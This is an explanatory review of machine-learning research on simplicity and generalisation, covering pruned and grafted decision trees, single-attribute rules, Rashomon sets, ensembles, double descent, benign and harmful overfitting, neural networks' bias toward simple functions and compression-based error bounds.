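The full tree and the tree that Webb pruned and then grafted are almost the same size, but their accuracy differs by 2.6 points. Pruning removed branches that fitted noise, and grafting added branches with some support from neighbouring examples. Pruning helped more than grafting here, and raised average accuracy on nine of the 13 data sets. But the improvement from pruning doesn't test the second razor, because a pruned tree usually fits the training data less well than the full one.

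Webb's result refutes the second razor as a universal rule, since a simple procedure can make trees larger and usually better while their fit to the training data stays the same. It does not show that large trees are generally better than small ones. Webb added branches only where the data gave some reason to, and he says he is not recommending complexity for its own sake. He suspects the razor seems to work because small trees often have other good qualities, such as covering more cases with each rule.

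Webb reports in *occams razor in machine learning*, a page about his publications, that a 1999 version of grafting reduced error as well as the original method while adding far less complexity. Much of the extra size in the original experiment was therefore unnecessary. He also found that the original method worked mainly by reducing variance, even though it made the trees bigger and people usually reduce variance by making models simpler.

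### One question is often nearly enough

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) tested how much accuracy a very small tree loses by comparing rules that use a single attribute with trees built by C4, the program that became C4.5. Holte's program made one rule for each attribute and kept the one with the fewest mistakes on the training data.

Over 16 data sets, these rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4's trees. Two data sets accounted for much of that difference. The best single rule got 67.6% right on a set of chess positions, where C4 got 99.2%, and 81.0% on soybean diseases, where C4 got 97.5%. On the other 14, the average difference was 3.1 points. C4's trees were also simpler to use than their size suggested. Averaged over the data sets, they needed 6.6 questions in the worst case but only 2.3 for a typical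 example.

A three-point difference can be large or small depending on the problem. On Holte's thyroid data, the single rule scored 97.2% and C4 scored 99.1%, so the rule made three times as many mistakes. On breast cancer, the single rule scored 68.7% and C4 scored 72.0%, while always guessing the most common outcome would have scored 70.3%. The two methods' scores were close mainly because neither had learned much.

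Holte's results support a weaker and more practical claim than the second razor, that severely restricting the model class often reduces accuracy only slightly. They don't support the second razor directly, because the single rules did not beat C4 on any of the 16 data sets and Holte did not compare models with the same training error. Holte recommends starting with simple rules and adding complexity only when it brings a matching gain in accuracy.

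### When an equally accurate simple model exists

Holte could not say in advance which data sets would suit simple rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues have since proposed that noise in the labels makes simple models competitive. A label is noisy if the recorded features do not determine it. For example, two people with the same criminal record may behave differently after they leave prison.

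In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit a data set about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) build on this observation in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. They define the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a class whose training error is within some small margin of the best, such as one percentage point. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

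Noise in the labels makes it harder to tell good models from bad ones. Suppose one model is wrong about 5% of cases and another about 15%. If chance flips 20% of the labels, their measured error rates become 23% and 29% on average, so the difference shrinks from ten points to six. The typical chance variation in the better model's error on 100 examples also grows, from about 2.2 points to 4.2. As a result, a learner with a large class of models to choose from is more likely to choose one that fits the noise.

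An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice this overfitting and switch to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to the labels of four real data sets and using cross-validation to choose the tree's depth. The more noise they added, the shallower the best tree was. They also computed Rashomon ratios for 19 data sets. The ratio is the share of models in a class that are nearly as good as the best one in it. It was larger in simpler classes, which makes it more likely that these nearly-as-good models include an even simpler one.

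The Rashomon ratio compares simple models only with the best model in their own class. The claim that simple models match complex ones depends on the earlier step, in which the analyst found that the simpler class did better on held-out data. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments, without tight theoretical bounds.

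*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives a more direct argument. It treats the models in a rich class as points in a space, with similar models close together. If the good models fill a large enough region, and every model in the rich class has a simpler one nearby, then at least one of the good models must be simple. The second condition fails when a problem needs detail that no simple model can approximate, as with Holte's chess positions.

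Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that very small models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tables of data with noisy outcomes. She contrasts such data with problems like image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair and complex neural networks do much better. When she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, partly from electrical records dating back to the 1880s, more complex methods did no better than a simple weighted sum of the features. The engineers could read the simple model, so they helped to find faults in the data, which improved overall accuracy.

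Breiman had believed that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin thinks he was misled by the simple models of his time, which were linear models and the trees built by his own program, CART. CART chooses one question at a time instead of searching for the best whole tree, so a good small tree may exist even when CART builds a poor one. Modern programs can find the best tree of a given size within seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

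*MurTree* (2020) reports that the best trees of limited size predict new data better than CART's trees do. Searching all trees of a given size compares far more candidates than CART does, which could cause the overfitting that Domingos described, but a strict limit on size keeps the class of trees small. The advantage is not always large, and *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (2024) reviews earlier comparisons that reached different conclusions. In a 1995 study, trees built one question at a time had a maximum depth about twice that of the true tree, but they lost almost no accuracy when the amount of data grew with the size of the true tree.

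If a simple model is as accurate as a more complex one, that is a reason to use it, as the first razor recommends. It does not follow that the smaller of two models with the same training error will usually be more accurate on new inputs.

### Why many trees beat one

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the second razor comes from *ensembles*, which combine the predictions of many models. In *bagging*, the learner draws random samples from the training data, with repetition, builds a tree from each one and combines their predictions by voting. A random forest, which Breiman also invented, adds more randomness by limiting the features each question can use. In *boosting*, the learner builds trees one after another, concentrating each new tree on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

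Voting helps because different trees make different mistakes. If five trees are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If all five always made the same mistakes, voting would not improve accuracy. Real trees fall between these extremes because they learn from overlapping data. Ali and Pazzani (1995), in *On the Link between Error Correlation and Error Reduction*, relate the benefit of an ensemble to how strongly its members' errors are correlated.

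An ensemble is far more complex to describe than a single tree. Five one-question trees, each using a different feature, can divide the inputs into 32 regions, and a single tree would need 32 leaves to do the same. Yet ensembles usually predict new data better than their individual trees do.

Elder (2003), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, replies that we should measure complexity by how a model behaves instead of how it looks. He uses a measure called *generalised degrees of freedom*. It involves adding a little random noise to the training outputs, running the whole learning procedure again and recording how much each prediction moves in response to the change in its own output. The sum of these sensitivities is the complexity:

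complexity = Σᵢ (change in prediction i) / (change in output i)

For the four-point example in the first section, the measure is 1 for the best constant, 2 for the best line and 4 for the cubic, which matches the number of coefficients in each. The cubic follows every change in the data exactly, so each of its four predictions contributes 1.

Elder tested the measure on 100 noisy points from a surface that a tree with four questions could describe perfectly. A single tree's complexity grew by about 3.67 for each question it was allowed, because the learner also searched for the best place to put the question. For five bagged trees, complexity grew by 3.05, about 17% less. When he added eight irrelevant inputs, the figures rose to 4.96 and 4.15. A finished tree that ignores the irrelevant inputs looks no more complex, but the learner had more chances to find accidental patterns. The measure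 therefore captures the effect of search, which Domingos thought a simple count of parts would miss.

Elder treats simplicity as a property of the learning procedure, closer to low capacity than to a short description. He says that this restores Occam's razor, but it does so almost by definition. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the expected difference between the squared training error and the error on fresh measurements at the same inputs is proportional to the generalised degrees of freedom. If two procedures have the same expected training error, the one with fewer generalised degrees of freedom must therefore have the lower expected error on those measurements. The measure is useful for predicting overfitting, but it gives no independent reason to expect simple models to be accurate. Elder's comparison of bagged and single trees also comes from one small artificial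 problem.

### Tables of data in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles of trees remain among the best methods for tables of data, such as medical or financial records. *TabArena* (2025) introduces a continually updated public benchmark of hand-picked data sets. In its first results, boosted trees were still strong, but neural networks matched them when the researchers allowed more computing time and combined several versions of each network. *Foundation models*, which learn from many other tables in advance, did best on smaller data sets. Combining different kinds of model gave better results than any earlier method.

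*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) extends the comparison to 51 data sets from the benchmark and lists seven tree-based methods, five neural networks, seven foundation models and two simple baselines. The foundation models take a new table's labelled examples as part of their input and predict the missing labels without adjusting their weights, so their inductive bias comes almost entirely from their earlier training.

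These results appear to conflict with Rudin's claim that small models are usually good enough. Part of the conflict arises because leaderboards rank methods even when the differences between them are tiny, while Rudin asks whether the differences are large enough to matter. She recalls that papers on noisy problems were full of very small improvements, some of which depended on how the researchers had prepared the data. The data sets also differ in how noisy they are, and by her argument, complex models should gain most where the labels are least noisy. To choose a model for a particular table, one can fit a small, carefully optimised model and a large ensemble and compare them on held-out data. If the ensemble wins by only a few tenths of a point, the small model may be the better choice, because people can check it.

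## How can a network fit its training data perfectly and still generalise?

Random forests often fit all their training examples and still predict well, and so do many large neural networks. A *neural network* passes its input through layers of simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects those in the next layer. The learner usually finds the weights by *gradient descent*, which starts with small values and repeatedly shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Such a network can predict well without contradicting learning theory. But its class is too rich for the guarantees that favour simple classes, and the learner does not accept a worse fit to get a simpler model, so the network's success needs another explanation.

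### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes and another 10,000 for testing. They then replaced every training label with a class drawn at random and retrained the same networks with the same settings. The random labels were unrelated to the photographs, so there was no pattern linking the two for the networks to learn.

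| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, with two regularisers | True | 100% | 89.05% |
| Inception, no regularisers | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception, no regularisers | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, no regularisers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, no regularisers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Inception is a network design for images, and the small version used here has about 1.6 million weights. The two regularisers were a penalty on large weights and training on randomly cropped copies of the photographs. Switching them off lowered test accuracy by about three points. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Switching off the regularisers there lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.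 Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps but cannot be the main reason that networks generalise.

These results show that gradient descent does not restrict the network to a low-capacity subset of the functions it can represent. If it did, the gap between training error and true error would be small for any labels. Every model has a true error of 90% on random labels, so the training error would also have been close to 90%, but it was zero. A guarantee based on capacity has to hold for every source of data, so here it would have to allow a gap of 90 points, and it cannot explain why the gap on the true labels was only 14 points. The network and training method were the same in both cases, so the explanation has to involve the labels.

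Wilson replies that the bound for short descriptions can separate the two cases. In the version that allows for training errors, if a model takes K bits in a code chosen before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples. Take n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. A network that fits perfectly and compresses to 4,000 bits has a true error of at most 17%. Random labels for 50,000 photographs take about 166,000 bits to store, so a network that reproduces them can't usually be much shorter than that, and the bound exceeds 100%. Wilson cites a published bound of 16.6% for a real network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10.

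### What noise does to the guarantees

Wilson's reply works for photographs, whose labels are nearly always right, but much less well when many labels are wrong. Suppose the best possible model errs on a share q of cases. Every model then has a true error of at least q, so a model with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least q. If q is 20%, the gap is at least 20 percentage points. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, no valid upper bound on the gap can then be smaller than q, however much data there is. An explanation of generalisation therefore needs to account for the *excess error*, the difference between a model's true error and q.

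The description-length bound is also too weak here. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves that every learner that fits its noisy labels perfectly must store all the noise in them. If 20% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, the noise amounts to 0.72 bits per example. The term under the square root then never falls below about 0.25, so the bound on the true error is at least about 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

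Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, show why so many bounds fail in this way. Bounds that ignore how the inputs are distributed must also hold when the new inputs are the training inputs with freshly measured outputs. A perfect fit does badly in that case. The cubic through the four points of the first section misses the true line y = x by 0, 1, 1 and 0 at those points, so its average squared error is 0.5, the same as the average squared noise. A better explanation has to use the fact that new inputs usually fall between the old ones.

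### Error that falls twice

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured the effect of growing a model class past the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. They trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits. Each model computed some number of fixed random features of the image, and training adjusted only the weights on those features.

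With few features, the test error followed the usual U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, the same as the number of training examples, where the model could just fit the data and its predictions were worthless. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern *double descent* and called the point where a perfect fit first becomes possible the *interpolation threshold*. They found a similar curve for a simple neural network trained on 4,000 digits. The threshold was at about 40,000 weights because the network had to match ten outputs per digit.

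The pattern is older than its name. Wilson traces it back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

### The fit that gradient descent finds

All models beyond the threshold have zero training error, so the learner's inductive bias has to decide which of them it returns. A single example is enough to show how gradient descent does this. Suppose its two features have the values 1 and 2 and its output is 5. A model with weights w₁ and w₂ fits it whenever

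w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The solutions include (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights in proportion to the current error times the features, so every step is in the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, it moves to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), halving the remaining error each time and approaching (1, 2).

This is the solution with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The squares add up to 5 for (1, 2), 6.25 for (0, 2.5), 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Gradient descent cannot reach (5, 0) from zero, since that would require a step in another direction. The solutions give different predictions on new inputs. For an input with features 1 and 0, (1, 2) predicts 1 and (5, 0) predicts 5.

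Bartlett and colleagues show that the same holds for any linear model with more weights than examples. Without any added penalty, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point, which is the one with the smallest norm if it starts from zero.

A larger, more complex class can contain a perfect fit with a smaller norm, so a learner that picks the smallest-norm fit can return a more regular function. If the example gains a third feature with the value 2, the equation becomes w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃ = 5. The old solution, now (1, 2, 0), still fits and its squares add up to 5, but (5/9, 10/9, 10/9) also fits and its squares add up to about 2.8. In a one-dimensional problem with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues found that the norm of the perfect fit fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve was visibly smoother.

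The same reasoning explains the peak. Suppose there are 100 examples, the features are independent and equally strong, and the noise in each output has an average squared size of 1. The learner uses ordinary least squares up to the threshold and the smallest-norm perfect fit beyond it. With p features, the average squared error due to noise is then p/(99 − p) below the threshold and 100/(p − 101) above it.

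| Features | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near the threshold, some combination of features barely varies across the 100 examples, and the learner has to put a very large weight on it to match the noise. With 1,000 features, the learner can match the noise by changing many weights slightly.

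The table leaves out the pattern the learner is supposed to find. With 1,000 equally strong features and 100 examples, the smallest-norm fit recovers only a tenth of each true weight on average, so it predicts badly even though noise adds little to its error. A smaller norm also doesn't reliably mean better predictions when the features differ. Zhang and colleagues fitted about 60,000 handwritten digits perfectly and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to about 390 and halved the error.

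### A simple part and a spiky part

For a perfect fit to be harmless, the learner has to capture the pattern in one way and the noise in another. Bartlett and colleagues describe such a model as a sum of two functions

f = f₀ + Δ

where f₀ is a simple part that predicts well, and Δ is a spiky part that corrects f₀ at the training examples and is close to zero almost everywhere else.

The mango shopper could build a model like this by averaging her verdicts on all the tasted mangoes within a certain distance of a new one in colour and softness, giving nearer ones more weight. If the weight grows without limit as the distance shrinks to zero, the model reproduces every verdict exactly, including the mistaken ones, but a mistaken verdict has little influence a short distance away. How well the model predicts depends on the radius, but she can't use training error to choose it, because that error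 is zero for every radius.

In linear models the data determine the split, and no one chooses a radius. Suppose there are 100 examples with one useful feature, whose values are typically around 1, and 10,000 useless ones with values around 0.01. The smallest-norm fit uses the useful feature for nearly all of the pattern, because matching it with the tiny features would take much larger weights. It then fits the noise by adjusting the 10,000 tiny features' weights. On a new input those adjustments largely cancel out, adding only about 1% of the noise's squared size to the squared error. The useful weight comes out about 1% too small, as it would under a mild penalty on large weights. With only 200 tiny features, the adjustments would add about as much squared error as the noise itself.

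*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett et al., 2019) gives the general condition under which a perfect fit can generalise in linear regression with well-behaved features. The data must vary strongly in a few directions, which the predictions mainly depend on, and weakly in very many others, which absorb the noise. The paper adds that this condition holds much more widely when the number of directions is large but finite than when it is infinite. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that replacing one training example can noticeably change a model that fits its data perfectly, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error.

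### Does the second descent survive a better measure of complexity?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that outside deep learning, the second fall in test error comes from plotting two ways of increasing model complexity on the same axis. In the random forest experiment, Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees. Extra leaves help the model fit the training data, while extra trees average out noise. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, neither produced double descent. They could also move the peak in test error, or remove it, by switching from leaves to trees at a different point.

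A similar change occurs in linear regression once there are more features than examples. The smallest-norm solution is then equivalent to compressing all the features into as many combinations as there are examples, and fitting those combinations by ordinary least squares. Adding more features therefore improves the combinations without increasing their number.

Curth and colleagues compare such models on one scale by counting their *effective parameters*. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs. To calculate the number of effective parameters, they square the weights and add them up for each new input, average the result over new inputs, and multiply by the number of training examples. With 100 examples, a learner that copies the output of the nearest example has 100 effective parameters, and one that averages the ten nearest has 10. In the table above,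 the fits with 10 features and with 1,000 features both have about 11 effective parameters. The test errors for trees, boosting and linear regression returned to the familiar U-shape when plotted against this measure.

This only partly restores the classical picture. As with Elder's measure for ensembles, a learner with fewer effective parameters reacts less to noise by definition. The number of effective parameters depends on the fitted model's predictions on new inputs, so it can't be calculated in advance from the size of the model class. It also doesn't show which learners will have few effective parameters.

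Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep learning. A neural network's prediction is not generally a weighted sum of training outputs, but Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, approximated it as one by treating each small training step as linear. In networks trained to tell cats from dogs, they found that double descent occurred alongside a growing difference between the effective parameters on training inputs and on new ones. The approximation is accurate for small training steps, but it would take a great deal of computation for the largest networks.

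Double descent may also matter little in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, call it an edge case. They note that the peak should disappear with suitable regularisation, and that it generally did not appear when researchers measured how language and image models improve with size. Belkin and colleagues themselves remark that, by their rule of thumb, a perfect fit to ImageNet may need around a billion weights. Many networks for that task had fewer, so they suggest the ordinary U-shaped curve may describe those networks better.

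### When a perfect fit does harm

Researchers distinguish three outcomes when a learner fits noisy labels perfectly. Overfitting is *benign* if the excess error shrinks to zero as the data grow, *tempered* if it settles at a moderate level, and *catastrophic* if the predictions become useless. Nikolaou compared five learners on an artificial problem with 4,096 training examples. One feature determined the correct label, 16 others were irrelevant, and 15% of the labels overall were flipped at random. All five learners fitted the training labels almost perfectly.

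| Learner | Excess error | Variation in predictions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table plus majority vote | 0.1% | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.5% | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4% | 0.406 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5% | 0.642 |
| Single full-depth tree | 13.1% | 0.660 |

Nikolaou designed the learner in the top row to make the simple and spiky parts explicit. It returns the stored label for any input it has already seen, and otherwise takes a vote among the examples that share the useful feature. The last column shows how much the prediction for a new input changes when the learner trains on a different sample. All five learners stored the same noise, but they differed greatly in how much it affected their predictions for new inputs.

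A smooth curve can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict poorly. If the inputs lie on a line, joining neighbouring data points with straight segments gives the smallest total squared slope of any curve through them. At each data point, the curve's error is that point's full noise. Halfway between two points, the curve averages their noise, which halves the expected squared error. Averaged over the line, the expected squared error from noise is two-thirds of the noise variance. More data doesn't reduce this, because it only shortens the segments.

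Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that if a perfect fit is within a constant factor of the smoothest possible one, its excess error stays above a positive constant with high probability, even with unlimited data. The result holds for any fixed number of input features and a range of smoothness measures. A smooth function that fits a noisy point must also be wrong in a neighbourhood around it. More data makes these neighbourhoods smaller but more numerous, so together they cover about as much of the space as before.

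Fitting noisy labels can do less harm when the inputs have more features. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kornowski and colleagues on small networks trained with randomly flipped labels. Overfitting was only tempered with a single input feature, but it was benign when the number of features exceeded roughly n² log n for n examples. For a thousand examples, that is several million features, and few real problems have nearly so many relative to their number of examples.

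Whether a perfect fit generalises depends on the number of features and on whether the pattern lies in directions the learner favours. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) analyses linear models whose data vary mainly in one direction. In these models, whether a perfect fit is benign, tempered or catastrophic depends on how strong that direction is and how closely it lines up with the target. There is no comparable theory for deep networks yet, and *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes it as unclear whether they have any universal mechanism for fitting noise harmlessly.

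A designer can still test for harm without such a theory. Nikolaou suggests training each candidate model twice, on separate halves of the data, and choosing the one whose two versions agree most on new inputs. This needs no new labels. On 15 real data sets with label noise, the performance gap between the chosen model and the best available one was 60% smaller than when models were chosen with ordinary held-out data. The method fails when a candidate underfits, because two versions of an overly simple model can agree on the same wrong answer.

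## Do neural networks prefer simple functions, and does that explain why they generalise?

A network that can fit its training data perfectly can usually do so with a huge number of functions, most of which predict badly on new inputs. Many researchers think networks generalise because they tend to end up with the simple ones. The evidence for this tendency is strong in networks small enough to measure. But this tendency explains good predictions only if the patterns people want to learn are simple in the same sense, and nobody has proved that they are.

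Here, "simple" mostly describes the function a network computes, but the compression bounds below measure simplicity by the length of a description of the network's weights.

### What random weights produce

A single unit can show the effect. Suppose it takes two yes-or-no inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds a third number and answers "yes" if the total is positive. There are 16 possible functions, or ways to answer yes or no to the four input combinations. If all three numbers are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit gives the same answer to every combination about 55% of the time, although only two of the 16 functions do so. It computes "yes only if both inputs are present" about 1.5% of the time, because the three numbers must balance more exactly to produce that function.

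Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the same effect in a ten-layer network in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of their 2023 paper. The network takes seven yes-or-no inputs, so it can compute any of 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They drew its weights at random 100 million times and recorded the function each time. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. Instead, the chance of drawing a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, so simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

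To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string in a fixed order and applied a Lempel–Ziv method, which counts the new patterns in a string from start to end. A string of all 0s scores very low, while a string of coin tosses scores high. They report that other complexity measures give similar results.

### Weakening the bias

Earlier studies had found this bias towards simple functions but could not change it much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good predictions. Mingard and colleagues changed the bias by varying the spread of the random weights from 1 to 8 in networks whose units respond along an S-shaped curve. The bias in these networks weakens as the spread increases. At a spread of 1, it is about as strong as in networks with the more common type of unit, which passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones.

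They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with a spread of 1 made far fewer mistakes than the one with a spread of 8. When the target was very complex, both did badly. The first network usually found a function simpler than the target, and the second usually found one more complex. The random learner from the no free lunch discussion, which picks at random from the functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance.

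The spread-8 network failed even though it still had a strong bias towards simple functions. By the estimate of Mingard and colleagues, it produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. This was not enough, because complex functions are so much more numerous. Suppose there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K and each has a probability proportional to

2^(−αK)

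The total probability of all functions of complexity K is then proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If α is 0.8, a single function of complexity 20 is 2⁸⁰ times as likely as a single function of complexity 120, but all the functions of complexity 120 together are about a million times as likely as all those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues found that the spread-1 network is close to the first case, with nearly equal probability at every level. The spread-8 network resembles the case where α is 0.8, and training could not overcome its tendency to produce complex functions.

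They also discarded every function above a set complexity limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As the limit rose further, the random learner's mistakes increased in proportion, but the spread-1 network's hardly changed. In the terms of the first section, the random learner needed a restriction bias, but the spread-1 network did not because its preference bias was already strong enough.

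Nobody can list all the possible functions on photographs and handwritten digits, so Mingard and colleagues used a different measure of complexity, which estimates how densely the boundaries between predicted classes are packed. Networks with more spread-out weights again produced more complex functions at random, and they had higher test error. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks with a stronger bias towards simple functions lost some of their advantage. These results match the small case, but the researchers could not calculate the probabilities needed to confirm the explanation for the image tasks.

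### How much gradient descent adds

These random draws describe untrained networks, but practitioners use networks trained by gradient descent. Bayes' rule gives one way to connect the two. The prior is the probability of each function under random weights, and the training data rule out every function that gets an example wrong. A function that is wrong on 8 of the 128 inputs has only about a 0.3% chance of getting all 64 training examples right. The data therefore eliminate most functions that differ much from the target, and the prior determines the relative probabilities of the rest. Mingard and colleagues used an approximate version of this calculation to predict the complexity of the functions that gradient descent finds, and their predictions were close for both networks and several training set sizes.

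The linear example from the previous section shows why the two methods can agree. Its two weights had to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and gradient descent starting from zero reached (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm. If someone instead draws both weights from a bell curve centred on zero and keeps only the pairs that satisfy the equation, those pairs cluster around (1, 2), because it is the solution nearest zero and therefore the most probable.

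Wilson describes a more direct test in which other researchers drew whole sets of weights at random until one fitted the data well. The resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. This "guess and check" method is far too slow for practical use, but its success suggests that a network's design provides most of the bias. Mingard and colleagues aim only to explain why networks with so much capacity generalise at all. They leave open why one network does better than another, and they expect the way gradient descent discovers useful features to matter there.

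### Networks used on data they were not built for

If networks favour simple functions in general, a network designed for one kind of data should be able to learn patterns in another. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this with convolutional networks, which process an image by applying the same small filter at every position. They turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images with one pixel per column, and trained small networks on them. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the design suits them badly. The networks still predicted well, and a guaranteed upper limit on their test error, based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the actual error.

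Goldblum and colleagues also examined the labels in real data. A network that predicts labels better than chance can be used to compress them, since probable labels need few bits. The bits for the encoded labels plus those for the compressed network give an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels. For most of the tables, this total was well below the number of bits needed to write the labels out directly. Random strings can hardly ever be shortened by more than a few bits, so these labels were almost certainly not random. The researchers conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all possible labellings, have little bearing on real problems.

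Language models show a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to more complex sequences. Its largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave more probability to the simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

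GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simplicity from the human text it was trained on. To test this, the researchers had untrained GPT-2 models, which are smaller and had random weights, generate ten-symbol sequences made from two symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated. Only 52 of the 1,024 possible sequences have a pattern of five symbols or fewer, but the untrained models generated sequences with short patterns exponentially more often than the rest. Trained models favoured short patterns even more strongly.

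The evidence that real data are simple is weaker than the evidence that networks prefer simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues showed that the labels are far from random, but such labels can still follow a rule too complex to learn. For example, a billion labels that follow a rule a million bits long are highly compressible, yet nobody could learn the rule from 50,000 examples. They also used networks to compress the labels, so only labels that networks can predict counted as simple.

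### A flexible class with a soft preference

These results fit Wilson's case for a soft inductive bias, which combines a flexible model class with a preference for simple solutions. He criticises a standard textbook example in which the Bayesian evidence favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. He argues that the result depends on a prior that lets the coefficients of high powers vary as much as those of low ones. With a prior that shrinks the higher coefficients, the evidence could favour a polynomial of any degree.

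Goldblum and colleagues applied the principle to image recognition. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, did well on sets of 50,000 photographs but poorly on the much larger ImageNet, while a large network called a vision transformer did the reverse. They trained both, averaged their outputs, and added a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination did about as well as the better network at each size.

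Wilson argues that adding weights to a network can strengthen its preference for simple functions as well as make it more flexible. His explanation is based on *flat* solutions, where the weights can change noticeably without much effect on the fit. A weight that must be correct to one part in a thousand takes about ten bits to write down, but if one part in four is enough, it takes two. Flat solutions therefore have short descriptions. As a network grows, they take up an increasing share of all the weight settings that fit, which makes them easier to find by any method. He cites measurements showing that larger trained networks had fewer directions in which a small change of weights hurt the fit, but he calls the reason for the stronger bias an open question.

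### Compressing a trained network

The description-length bound in the previous section limits a network's true error if someone can write the network down in few enough bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found a way to get the number of bits low. ("PAC-Bayes" guarantees use a prior over models instead of a count of them.) Before looking at the data, they fix random starting weights θ₀ and a table P of random directions. Training can move the weights only along those directions:

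θ = θ₀ + Pw

θ may contain millions of weights, but w may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training also rounds each number in w to one of a few levels. Anyone can regenerate θ₀ and P without the data, so the description only has to include w, the levels and a few design choices.

The compressed network for handwritten digits took up 0.38 kilobytes, about 3,100 bits, while the 60,000 labels it was trained on take about 199,000 bits to write out. The table gives the resulting upper limits on true error, which hold with 95% confidence.

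| Images | Prior chosen without the data | Prior fitted to part of the data | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 32.8% | 10.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

The 16.6% bound that Wilson cites for CIFAR-10 uses a fitted prior. Lotfi and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on part of the data, then counted only the bits needed to describe further changes. They found almost no further change, so the bound is in effect a test of the first network on held-out examples. They say that such bounds do not explain generalisation, and that their weaker bounds without a fitted prior are the informative ones.

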